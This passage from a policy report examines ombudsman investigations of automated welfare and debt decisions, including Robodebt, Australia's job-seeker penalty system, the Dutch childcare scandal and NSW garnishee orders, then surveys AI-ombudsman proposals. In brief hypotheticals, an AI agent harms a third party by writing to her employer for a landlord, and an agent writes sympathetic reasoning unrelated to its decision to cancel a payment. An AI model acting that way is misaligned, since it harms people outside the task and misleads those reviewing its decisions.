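A 10% recovery fee could bring the false debt to A$6,435. The worker might have confirmed the figures himself, because the annual total on his screen was correct. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a security guard, "Mr S", who did this and was billed A$3,777.43 when he owed nothing.

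Averaging could also help people, for instance if they earned most of their pay in the fortnights when they were on benefit. But the department had not modelled how many debts were too high and how many too low.

The software greatly increased the number of people affected. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, but the department expected to carry out 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. Staff could also use legal powers to get information from employers. The department stopped asking employers for it, so people had to find payslips that were sometimes five years old or from firms that no longer existed.

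### What the ombudsman wrote in 2017

The office received 241 complaints about the system between November 2016 and January 2017. A senior official there proposed an own-initiative investigation in January because of stakeholder feedback and media coverage, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Richard Glenn, the acting ombudsman, published his report in April.

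Glenn wrote in his summary that "we are satisfied the debts raised by the OCI are accurate" (OCI was the system's official abbreviation), but only on the information the department had when it made each decision. By this standard, even the A$5,850 debt in the example is accurate, because the software calculated it correctly from the numbers it had. About 20% of the people asked to explain a discrepancy turned out to owe nothing. Glenn objected to calling this an "error rate" and considered it reasonable for the department to ask for an explanation.

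In Glenn's case studies, one woman's debt fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 after staff looked at her actual earnings, and another's fell from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55. Both women, like Mr S, had complained that the department was averaging their income. They had correctly identified the fault, but Glenn mostly treated it as a failure to explain the system and help people use it.

He made eight recommendations, including clearer letters, more help with finding evidence and an evaluation before the department expanded the system. He also suggested that the department test a large sample of debts and reconsider who should bear the risk when information was missing. If he had pursued those two suggestions, he might have found the main problem.

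Later accounts differ on what Glenn said about the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) states that he found the system consistent with legislation and policy, and cites a page in his technical appendix. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt in 2022 and 2023, criticised him for not commenting on whether averaging was lawful. Glenn's summary fits the Royal Commission's account better, since it covers accuracy, fees, letters and service but not whether the law allowed averaging.

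Readers at the time also interpreted the report in opposite ways. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) presented it as a condemnation. The minister, Alan Tudge, tweeted that it "shows system calculates debt accurately", according to Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink’s “Deficient” Robo-Debt System* (2017). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's own announcement, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017), said that poor usability and communication had affected the quality of decisions.

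The department accepted all eight recommendations. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying them out. Glenn's successor mentioned four further recommendations in a submission, *Inquiry into Centrelink’s compliance program* (Manthorpe, 2019). Robodebt would therefore have looked like a success in the office's compliance figures, even though the department was still using averages to claim money that people did not owe.

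The government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. Albanese writes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that the scheme ended in 2020, after a Federal Court ruling in late 2019. By then the government had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The government cancelled the remaining debts based on averaging and promised refunds.

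### How officials misled the investigation

Glenn thanked the Department of Human Services for its cooperation, but officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had kept important information from his office.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report sets out the Royal Commission's findings about what happened next. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the department, did not mention this advice when she met the ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. The department later sent the ombudsman's office a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice, which the Royal Commission found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In an accompanying explanation, the department falsely claimed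 that the scheme had changed since 2014 and that the old advice had concerned a different proposal. It withheld the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that the claim was false.

The office eventually saw the 2014 advice, but without the document that showed it applied to Robodebt. The Royal Commission still held Glenn partly responsible. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, the commission found that he had failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by neither obtaining nor recommending outside legal advice, and that his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". This seems fair because, although the deception made the mistake easier, government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality in writing, which was a good reason to ask an independent lawyer.

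Other safeguards failed besides the ombudsman. The Royal Commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also criticises the privacy regulator, the office that coordinates government legal services and the tribunal that heard welfare appeals.

In March 2026, nine years after the meeting, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because the case against her would have relied partly on admissions and statements that were inadmissible in a criminal court. It cleared Catherine Halbert, whom the Royal Commission had referred to it over the same investigation.

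### A duty to help the ombudsman

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations to stop officials from obstructing the ombudsman again. The first (21.1) was to place a legal duty on the heads of departments and agencies to make sure their organisations used their "best endeavours" to assist an investigation, with a matching duty on individual public servants. The second (21.2) was to give the ombudsman a new power to obtain information, modelled on one the Auditor-General already had.

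The government accepted both and introduced a bill in October 2024. A Senate committee received eight submissions on the bill (Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, *Chapter 1*, 2025) and asked for only one minor change (InnovationAus, *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*). The Senate passed the bill in February 2025.

Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) took effect on 15 February. The duty to assist the ombudsman covers all the ombudsman's functions, which is broader than the Royal Commission proposed. The ombudsman can also log in to an agency's records remotely, after giving written notice of when it will do so, and copy anything relevant to an investigation. An agency head who does not provide reasonable help with this access commits an offence,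 unless helping would create an unacceptable security risk. The maximum penalty is 10 penalty units (A$3,300 when the Act began).

Remote access also covers companies that provide services for a government body under contract. If a department hired a company to run an AI agent, the ombudsman could therefore look at the company's records directly. The Act gives similar powers over private health insurers and brokers, firms that work for them, and colleges in the government's loan scheme for vocational students. These powers are a useful precedent for giving an ombudsman access to private companies' systems, though they cover only a few sectors.

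Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, was too optimistic when he said the bill would "ensure this can never happen again" (Dreyfus). Under the Act, the duty to assist carries no penalty of its own, and an official prepared to mislead an investigator may well ignore it. The remote access is probably more valuable. In 2017 it might have let investigators find the lawyers' instructions themselves, if they had known to look for them and the Attorney-General had not certified that the documents had to stay secret.

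The Royal Commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the proposal but had not set up the body by November 2024, according to its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024).

### When "must" became "may"

The second system enforces the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of penalties for job seekers who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or break other conditions of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs it, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, applies the penalties. Private companies under contract record failures as demerits. A job seeker with five demerits enters a "Penalty Zone" if Services Australia considers them capable of meeting their requirements. In that zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second.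 After the third, the payment stops for at least four weeks and they have to reapply.

Until April 2022 the law required officials to impose these penalties if a job seeker had failed persistently and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed *must* to *may*, so officials had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response, for example if the job seeker had missed a morning appointment but come in later that day.

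The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that neither agency changed the software. An official still decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer immediately cancelled the payment, without anyone making the decision that the new law required.

DEWR had intended the new wording to reflect existing practice and expected nothing to change. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the wording. In April 2021, Services Australia saw a draft of the bill and told DEWR it was "critically important" to meet about the removal of "must" and other points. Within days, DEWR repeated that processes would stay the same, and the ombudsman found no sign of further objections. Later quality checks missed the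 problem because both agencies assumed the automatic step was legal.

The same law required DEWR's head to issue a set of protections for job seekers who use digital services, covering fairness, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, DEWR still had only a draft.

### How the ombudsman found out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The new discretion takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter raise the problem |
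| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses these cancellations |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the ombudsman's office |
| 4 February 2025 | The ombudsman announces an investigation |
| August 2025 | First report |
| December 2025 | Second report |

DEWR's head wrote to the ombudsman with concerns on 4 December 2024. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service, which campaigns on poverty, raised similar concerns, and the media were reporting faults in the system. The ombudsman's first report does not mention any individual complaint that prompted the investigation.

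The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that DEWR and Services Australia received 11,652 complaints about employment services between July 2022 and July 2024. But 94% were about the private companies, and most of those concerned poor service. DEWR could not say what the outcomes of the complaints were, because its database did not store them in a usable form.

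Complaints did not reveal the fault. A lawyer found it by comparing the process with the statute. Job seekers who lost a payment had no reason to know that Parliament had changed one word, or that an official should have taken an extra step. They could complain that a decision was harsh without realising that it was unlawful.

### Unlawful cancellations and slow refunds

The ombudsman found that both agencies had acted "contrary to law". The cancellations affected 964 people, some more than once, for a total of 985 decisions. Some outlets mistakenly report 9,642 people. The first report has "964" followed by the mark for footnote 2, and the two ran together when somebody copied the text.

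The first report also criticised DEWR for taking almost ten months to pause the cancellations after learning of the problem, and nearly five more months to tell the ombudsman. It made seven recommendations, including that DEWR keep cancellations paused until they complied with the law, issue the missing protections, and plan how to correct large-scale errors. DEWR accepted all seven, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it.

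First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average 16% of the people using the same employment services. The software cancelled payments in the same way for everyone who reached the last step, so the disparity must have arisen earlier, when companies and officials decided who had failed to meet a requirement and whose excuse was reasonable. The figures do not show which of these decisions caused it. There is good reason to doubt the companies' decisions, though, because Services Australia rejected 27% of the 18,170 failures in the Penalty Zone that it investigated over roughly the same period, often because the person had been ill or had misunderstood the requirement.

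DEWR started contacting the 964 people in June 2025. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. It recommended payment for 603 people based on its own files. It asked the other 361 for more information, and 54 replied. Of those, 37 qualified, and DEWR found another 11 people eligible when it reviewed the files again. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each.

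The second report called this approach unfair. The agencies had made the error, yet job seekers had to find evidence about events up to three years old. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it. Its final letter to people who qualified did not state the amount, which came separately from Services Australia. Anyone who had borrowed money or missed a bill because of the cancellation had to make another claim, and by 1 December nobody had. It seems more likely that the process deterred people than that they had no further losses.

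The replies support the ombudsman's criticism. Around two thirds of the people who sent information qualified. People with strong cases were probably more likely to reply, but at least some of the 307 who did not reply would presumably have qualified. Repaying everyone whose payment had been unlawfully cancelled would have been simpler. This would have compensated some people who might have lost the money under a lawful decision, but at about A$1,400 each, paying the remaining 313 people would have cost less than half a million dollars.

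The second report made eight recommendations, mostly about clearer letters, better complaint information and closer supervision of the companies. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. Services Australia did not accept a recommendation to review automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone and ideally give people five days to respond before being suspended, saying this was for DEWR to decide.

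On 17 December 2025, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced money for human decision-makers to consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. It also promised more compensation for unlawful cancellations, with a "straightforward" application process. Reductions and cancellations were still paused. The additional compensation could reach many more people than the first round, because the 964 people lost their payments under only one legal provision. The ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000.

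### Why the second investigation went better

| | Robodebt, 2017 | Targeted Compliance Framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the alert | Stakeholders and the media, alongside many complaints | The department, a welfare council and the media |
| Access to evidence | Officials misled the office about legal advice | The department disclosed the fault, but late |
| Judgement on legality | No clear finding on averaging | Contrary to law |
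| Speed | About three months, early in the scheme | Six months from announcement to first report, after cancellations had stopped |
| Remedy | Mostly better letters and support; refunds came later, after legal defeat | Repayments to 604 people by 1 December 2025 |

If the 2017 investigation had found averaging unlawful, it could have prevented much of the harm, because the department resumed the scheme after Glenn's report and ran it for more than two years. The first report of 2025 reached the right conclusion but came too late to prevent any of the 985 cancellations.

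The office was more willing to call something unlawful than in the earlier investigation, perhaps because the Royal Commission had criticised that investigation. The new Act probably does not explain the change, because the ombudsman relied on a section of the Ombudsman Act that the 2025 amendments did not change, and the report does not describe any remote search of the agencies' records.

The second case was also much easier for the Ombudsman, because DEWR had already received legal advice, paused the cancellations and admitted the problem. Officials defended Robodebt, which was a budget measure worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2025 reports therefore do not show whether the office would now challenge a large scheme that a department insisted was lawful.

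The investigations show that agencies can still give an investigator wrong information under the new duty. DEWR first told the ombudsman that it had built an app to spot companies misusing the penalties. It said the app was unfinished only after the office asked for details. There is no suggestion that anybody lied.

The ombudsman can't take full credit for the repayments either, because DEWR began contacting people two months before the first report came out. The investigation was already under way by then, though, and may have led DEWR to act sooner.

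### What would be harder with an AI agent

Both systems followed fixed rules, so one well-chosen example could reveal the fault. Averaging would always overcharge the casual worker in the invented example. An AI agent reviewing benefit claims, however, might handle thousands correctly and go wrong only when, say, a payslip was hard to read. An investigator would have to check a sample and could easily miss the problem. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. In a sample of 300, the chance falls to about 5%.

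Finding everyone affected by an agent's mistakes would also be harder. DEWR could list all 985 cancellations because each came from the same automatic step. An agent's mistakes might have no common cause in the records, so somebody would have to review cases one at a time. Rerunning the old cases might not help, because an agent can give different answers to the same question and the company may have replaced the model since.

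Discretion would be the hardest part to judge. The Australian software plainly did not exercise any. An AI agent could write a sympathetic paragraph about a job seeker's illness and homelessness and then cancel the payment, and the paragraph would be weak evidence that either had affected the decision. One way to test this would be to run the case many times with and without the homelessness in the file and see whether the results changed. Even if they did, the decision might still be unlawful. In its guidance, the ombudsman says that courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

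An agent's instructions might be easier to check, because people often write them in ordinary language and an investigator could compare them with the law without a programmer. If the instructions said to cancel the payment whenever there was no reasonable excuse, a lawyer would quickly notice the conflict with the word "may" in the law.

Finally, DEWR knew the name of everybody whose payment it had cancelled, but still heard back from only 54 of the 361 people it asked for information. In the landlord example, the woman whose employer received the letter was never the landlord's tenant. So even if an investigator proved the agent had made the same mistake hundreds of times, there might be no customer list naming her or the other victims.

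## Investigations of automated decisions by other ombudsmen

In 2017, the year Glenn missed the main fault in Robodebt, the Dutch National Ombudsman investigated a similar scandal and reached the right conclusions, but the families he wrote about still waited more than two years for compensation. In New South Wales, an ombudsman questioned whether an automated system was lawful, and the agency made changes before the report came out. Investigators of newer AI systems face a more basic difficulty, because the records they need may not exist.

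### 232 families and one childminding agency

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance. The benefits office, part of the tax administration, pays it in advance and settles the amount the following year. Parents must then be able to show how many hours of care they used, what it cost and that they paid every bill.

*Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"; Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) describes the ombudsman's investigation of the case. In 2012 and 2013 the benefits office received tips about possible abuse of the allowance by people using childminders. A specialist fraud team analysed the tips. Inspectors then visited 20 childminders unannounced and later examined the books of the agency that had placed the children. They found missing and inconsistent time sheets but reached no conclusion about whether individual parents were entitled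 to the money.

In July 2014 the benefits office nevertheless decided to end the allowance of all the parents using the agency, about 232 families, from 1 September. The law set out four steps: ask for evidence, send a reminder, suspend payment and, if the claim proved wrong, end it. The office ended the allowance first, asked for evidence afterwards, and skipped the reminder and the suspension. It told the ombudsman that asking first would have given parents a chance to create evidence.

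Many parents could not pay for childcare without the allowance. The office read the law to mean that a parent who had not paid all the year's bills was entitled to no allowance for that year. So it also claimed back what it had paid for January to August, and in many cases for 2012 or 2013 too.

When parents tried to apply again from 1 September, the computer rejected the application because the system already had that date as the end of the old claim. The office said that an application from 2 September would have worked, but it had deliberately not told the parents this. Their lawyer disputed that such an application would have worked.

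Parents filed 390 objections. Writing a good one was hard because the office did not say in its letters which documents were missing. The office missed the legal deadline in 41% of cases, by an average of 18 months.

In February 2016 a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained to the ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, that the office had not answered seven objections from three clients. She also pointed out that it had stopped the allowance of every family at the agency. Van Zutphen chose to investigate the treatment of all the families, not just the seven late replies.

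In his August 2017 report, he concluded that the office had in effect declared them guilty in advance. He recommended that it follow the legal steps in future, tell parents which documents were missing, apologise, offer compensation and recheck rejected objections. The recheck was necessary because the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, had ruled in March 2017 that the office had improperly stopped one parent's allowance.

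### What the government agreed to

Letters published by the Ministerie van Financiën (2017), the Dutch finance ministry, show that a ministry can accept recommendations without offering compensation. In November 2017 the ministry replied that it was following the recommendations and that in July 2016 it had stopped ending allowances while investigations were under way. It told parents who thought they had suffered a loss to submit a claim under the ordinary rules. By February 2018 three parents had done so, and the benefits office had rejected all three claims.

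The ministry also reported in February that the office had rechecked 55 closed files and awarded some or all of the allowance in five. The ministry could not say how many parents had received an apology. Van Zutphen called this answer unsatisfactory because he could not tell whether the ministry had carried out his recommendation. But he accepted that the office could assess compensation claims one by one, and asked it to be generous.

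The ministry's next letter, in May 2018, gave a full count. It now put the number of families at 235.

| Position in May 2018 | Parents |
|---|---|
| Payments restarted after checks in 2014 | 14 |
| Some or all of the allowance awarded later | 120 |
| Treated as not entitled | 77 |
| No final decision | 24 |

Most of the 77 parents had never objected. The ministry took this as proof that they had not been entitled to the money and refused to send them an apology. But about 120 of the 142 parents whose objection procedures had finished got back at least part of the allowance, so some of those who never objected would probably have succeeded too.

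The Council of State went further in April 2019, ruling that one mother was not to blame for leaving bills unpaid after the office had stopped her money. The office had to treat the missing advances as if she had paid them to the agency, which entitled her to the allowance for the whole year. In May, Van Zutphen asked the government to find a proper solution for other parents in her position, even if their cases were legally closed.

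The state secretary responsible, Menno Snel, suspended debt collection from these families on 13 June 2019, 22 months after the ombudsman's report. He left it to an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, to find a solution. That November the committee found that the office had been institutionally biased, and the government decided to compensate the families.

The ombudsman's report covered fewer than 1% of the more than 40,000 parents the government has since recognised as victims.

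### Why a correct report changed so little

A committee of the House of Representatives of the States General questioned ministers and officials under oath in 2020. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), its report, describes how they came to see the case as isolated and already solved. The benefits office had quit stopping payments to whole groups in 2016, and officials assured two successive state secretaries that it could not happen again. Neither state secretary asked whether it had happened to other families before then. Snel remembered thinking the ombudsman's report was "powerful stuff", but it came to seem less important because his officials were already acting on its recommendations.

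The office also had stronger evidence of its own wrongdoing than ministers saw. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house legal adviser, wrote a memo concluding that the office had acted reprehensibly and recommending settlements with the parents. The managers discussed only how to proceed, and nobody mentioned the memo when advising the state secretaries on their response to the ombudsman. In September 2017 Snel's predecessor, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily serious harm, an answer he later called "idiotic".

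Van Zutphen gave his own account to another parliamentary committee in October 2023, recorded in the *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. He said he had offered to discuss his report with the house's finance committee but heard nothing back. He considered his work finished because he had sent the report to parliament and the government had promised to carry out the recommendations. He said he could force the government to account for itself only with parliament's help.

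That defence is reasonable up to a point. A Dutch ombudsman can see all documents except state secrets, enter any premises and question people under oath, but cannot order anyone to pay. Van Zutphen also admitted a mistake unrelated to his powers. He had deliberately limited the investigation to one agency, and said he would now add a few questions about whether there were more cases. His own report quotes an instruction to staff with the code "CAF11". CAF was the fraud team's abbreviation, and the number might have prompted someone to ask whether there were ten other cases.

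The complaints he received afterwards were also misleading. When his staff raised an individual case, the benefits office corrected it, and he did not receive thousands more complaints. He took this as a sign that the office was keeping its promises. But the office's response to a call from an ombudsman reveals little about how it treated parents who never contacted him, and correcting cases one at a time can make a widespread fault look like a few isolated errors.

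His testimony is less reliable on one point. He said the office had rejected his recommendation to recheck rejected claims, but the letters show that it rechecked 55 files. He may have been thinking of claims for the last four months of 2014. Until the court ruled in 2019, the office kept refusing those claims when parents had not paid all their bills.

### What the software did and what people did

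People were responsible for most of what happened to these 232 families in the Dutch scandal, which writers often cite as a warning about algorithms. Tips and a fraud team's analysis brought the families under suspicion, and officials decided to stop the payments. Van Zutphen testified that the decisions to reclaim money were not automated. The clearest fault in the software was the blocked application date, and staff could have told parents how to get around it.

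The harshness came mainly from the law and the way officials and courts applied it. Van Zutphen gave the example of a parent who receives €100,000 and can account for €80,000 of it. The office demanded the full amount back instead of the obvious €20,000, although everyone involved knew that most of the money had gone on childcare. If officials also recorded "intent or gross negligence", the parent could not get an affordable repayment plan.

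The 2020 inquiry blamed parliament and the government for passing a law without a hardship clause, the tax administration for treating parents as a group, and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials had worked on an "80/20" basis, accepting that they would also harm some innocent parents.

Automated risk selection harmed other families. The benefits office used a model trained on past cases to select applications for staff to check, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. The 2020 inquiry did not examine it because nationality and risk profiles were outside its remit.

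The model affected who came under scrutiny, while the law and the officials decided what happened to them. A fair model would have spread the checks more evenly, but a parent it selected could still have had to repay €100,000 over a €20,000 gap. A hardship clause would have softened the penalties without making the selection fair. An ombudsman investigating an AI agent would need to examine both the agent and the deployer's instructions, since the instructions can be unfair even when the agent follows them perfectly.

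### Emptied bank accounts in New South Wales

Revenue NSW collects unpaid fines for the Australian state of New South Wales. It can send a bank a garnishee order, which requires the bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. After Revenue NSW automated the process, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19.

The state's ombudsman started looking into the system because people, many of them on welfare benefits, complained that the orders had emptied their accounts. At first the office treated this mainly as a problem of hardship. During their discussions, Revenue NSW set a minimum balance that an order had to leave in the account and tried to screen out vulnerable people.

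The ombudsman still doubted that the system was lawful. The law said that a particular official *may* make a garnishee order, which gave that official a choice. It was unclear whether the official had made that choice if a computer selected the debtor and issued the order. The Australian job seekers' case later also depended on the word *may*.

Unlike Glenn, the NSW Ombudsman sought advice from outside barristers, who said in 2020 that the fully automated process had been unlawful because no authorised person had made the decision. By then Revenue NSW had added a staff member to approve orders in bulk, but the barristers questioned whether that was enough. A person who approves thousands of orders from a summary may be no more involved in each one than if they had only started the automated process.

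The ombudsman published the advice in November 2021 in a report to the state parliament, *The new machinery of government*, together with guidance for other agencies. It made no formal finding of misconduct against Revenue NSW. This seems mild for a system that had issued more than a million orders in a year, though most of the people affected presumably did owe the fines, unlike the victims of Robodebt. The harm came from how and when the money was taken, which makes it harder to say what a fair refund would be.

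The office also looked for other cases, as Van Zutphen wished he had done. It commissioned a survey of automated decision-making across the state's agencies and councils. The survey, published in 2024, identified 275 systems in use or planned.

### AI use that nobody writes down

The European Ombudsman has started to examine AI in the EU's own administration and has made suggestions about how the European Commission uses AI in its decisions. The office can make suggestions without proving that AI changed the result of any particular case, but for the same reason they may do little for a person who has already lost a case.

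In October 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve how it records the use of AI by outside experts who evaluate bids for EU funding. Without such records, an investigation may be unable to establish how an expert used AI. The ombudsman's office has a legal right to inspect the Commission's files, which should contain the expert's scores and comments but may not contain what the expert typed into a chatbot at home or the chatbot's reply.

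A rejected applicant who suspects that a chatbot wrote the assessment would then have only its wording as evidence, and people are poor at recognising AI-written text. The ombudsman could ask the expert, but the expert has an obvious reason to play down any use of AI. A rule that experts must declare any AI use when they submit an assessment would give the ombudsman a statement to check, though it would not catch experts who lie.

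The same could happen with the landlord's letter if he had used an agent through a personal account and kept only the finished text.

### When the documents do not describe the tests

Dutch public bodies increasingly publish registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city. They focused on Avola, a system that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, so it should be much easier to check than an AI agent.

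The register listed 18 systems in use and two that the city had retired. Its entry for Avola stated that the city had assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but did not give the findings. The city gave the researchers the fundamental-rights assessment, which mentions but does not describe "legal tests" done before the system went into use. Its answer to a question about error rates is that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify.

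De Troya and colleagues describe how this gap could cause an ombudsman's investigation to fail. In their scenario, a citizen who has lost a benefit complains, the ombudsman asks how the city turned the law into software, and the city sends the assessment. The ombudsman learns that somebody tested the system, but not which cases they tried or how many it got wrong, so the ombudsman cannot give the citizen a proper answer.

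This complaint is hypothetical and comes from a safety analysis. Only eight people took part in the study, two of them from a municipal ombudsman's office. The scenario also assumes that the ombudsman relies on existing documents. A real ombudsman could demand the test results, question the developer or, best of all, make up applicants whose entitlement is clear and ask the city to run them through Avola.

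An ombudsman's staff might not think of doing this. The two who took part added less to the researchers' map of the system than the other participants did. One explained that their work was about "the human interest" and that thinking in systems was completely different. The other noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. These are good instincts for handling a complaint, but an office that wants to test software would probably also have to hire people who enjoy thinking in systems.

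The gap in the documents would matter more with an AI agent, because rerunning an old case may not give the same answer. The original test results might then be the only evidence of how the agent behaved when it made the mistake. They would be useful only if the company had recorded what it tested.

### Comparing the cases

| | Dutch childcare allowance | New South Wales debt orders |
|---|---|---|
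| Who raised the alarm | A lawyer, over seven unanswered objections | People whose accounts had been emptied |
| What the ombudsman could examine | Letters, instructions to staff, inspection findings and officials' explanations | How the process worked and what the law required |
| What changed early | The office stopped ending payments during investigations in July 2016, a year before the report | A minimum balance and screening for vulnerable people, before the report |
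| What came late or not at all | Debt collection paused after 22 months; compensation came later still | No formal finding of misconduct; doubts about the law remained after staff began approving orders |

In both cases the agency changed its future practice before the ombudsman published anything. Such changes cost relatively little and let an agency present the problem as solved. Compensation for people already harmed was much harder to get, and in the Netherlands it took another court ruling, pressure from members of parliament and an advisory committee. González Pérez took the case to a member of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt, after her talks with the benefits office failed. The report might have had even less effect without their persistence.

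Both ombudsmen learned of the problem from people who knew which agency had taken or stopped their money. Neither case shows that an ombudsman can find victims who do not know whom to blame. The European example is only weeks old and the register example is partly hypothetical, so they do not show this either.

These cases are also unusual. Van Zutphen told the committee in 2023 that his office hears from 25,000 to 30,000 people a year and carries out about 100 in-depth investigations. It settles most of the rest by sending people to the right official or stepping in informally, and those cases seldom lead to a published report. Researchers and journalists pay most attention to the investigations that exposed a scandal or failed to stop one. An ombudsman's staff may have corrected hundreds of automated mistakes with a phone call and missed as many others without anyone noticing.

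## Designs for a body that hears complaints about AI agents

People have proposed an AI ombudsman since at least 2022, but no proposal has yet produced a working complaint body. Most give little detail on the points that matter to the woman in the landlord example, such as whether a stranger may complain and who must keep the records. There are four broad ways to build such a body, and each would handle her complaint differently.

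### Proposals so far

Ogunleye's *AI's Redress Problem* (2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommended ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress, including an ombudsman. The ombudsman would be an "independent arbiter of disputes or complaints", according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*, and would also keep a public collection of AI incidents so that companies could learn from each other's mistakes. The paper addressed governments and companies in general, so no particular legislature had to respond to it. Masaar's *Redress and Remedy* makes a similar recommendation.

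In *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the British government to explore an "AI ombudsman", starting with a pilot. The office would help people resolve complaints in sectors with no formal way to do so, refer those it could not help to a regulator, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. The institute also suggested linking the office to a "backstop regulator" for sectors that nobody fully regulates.

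The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the office to have a mandate to represent the individual, but an ombudsman normally favours neither side. A company could fairly object to a ruling from the complainant's own representative, so an office that both represented complainants and ruled on their complaints would need separate staff for each job.

*Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* (2023), by the consumer group CHOICE, supported a digital ombudsman, which Australia's competition regulator had already recommended. The ombudsman would decide complaints from consumers harmed online, including by AI systems, and refer other complaints elsewhere. CHOICE argued that people may not know whether their problem concerns privacy, human rights or consumer law, but would recognise that it happened online. A separate AI Commissioner would investigate and penalise companies.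 In December 2023, the government responded to the competition regulator's recommendation by first asking platforms to draw up voluntary standards for handling complaints themselves.

In recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed a narrower role for a new or existing body, which would monitor and audit automated government decisions for technical faults, unfairness, bias and difficulty of use, but would not hear complaints. The government accepted the proposal but had not set up the body by November 2024. Recommendation 17.1 called for a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed, and for agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

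In March 2026 Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house, wrote to the digital ministry to propose a federal AI ombudsman. According to the Russian news site www1.ru, the office could take complaints from people and organisations about decisions made with AI, analyse errors in algorithms, help settle disputes before they reached court and make recommendations to government bodies. It is unclear whether the ministry replied.

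The latest British proposal is for a regulator that would also take complaints. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single statutory body that would be the central contact point for concerns about AI, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026). The body could also take systems off the market, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The government's reply was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published their *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (Open Rights Group, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework.

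On 29 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill specifically about AI agents for comment. He had not yet introduced it when DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) appeared two days later. The bill would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Providers would also have to link each agent to the identity of the person operating it, according to Paubox.

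That link would help an investigator, but the bill mainly aims to make agents serve their users. The landlord's agent was trying to serve him when it wrote to the woman's employer. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* also relays a doubt about enforcement: the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners.

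### Four designs

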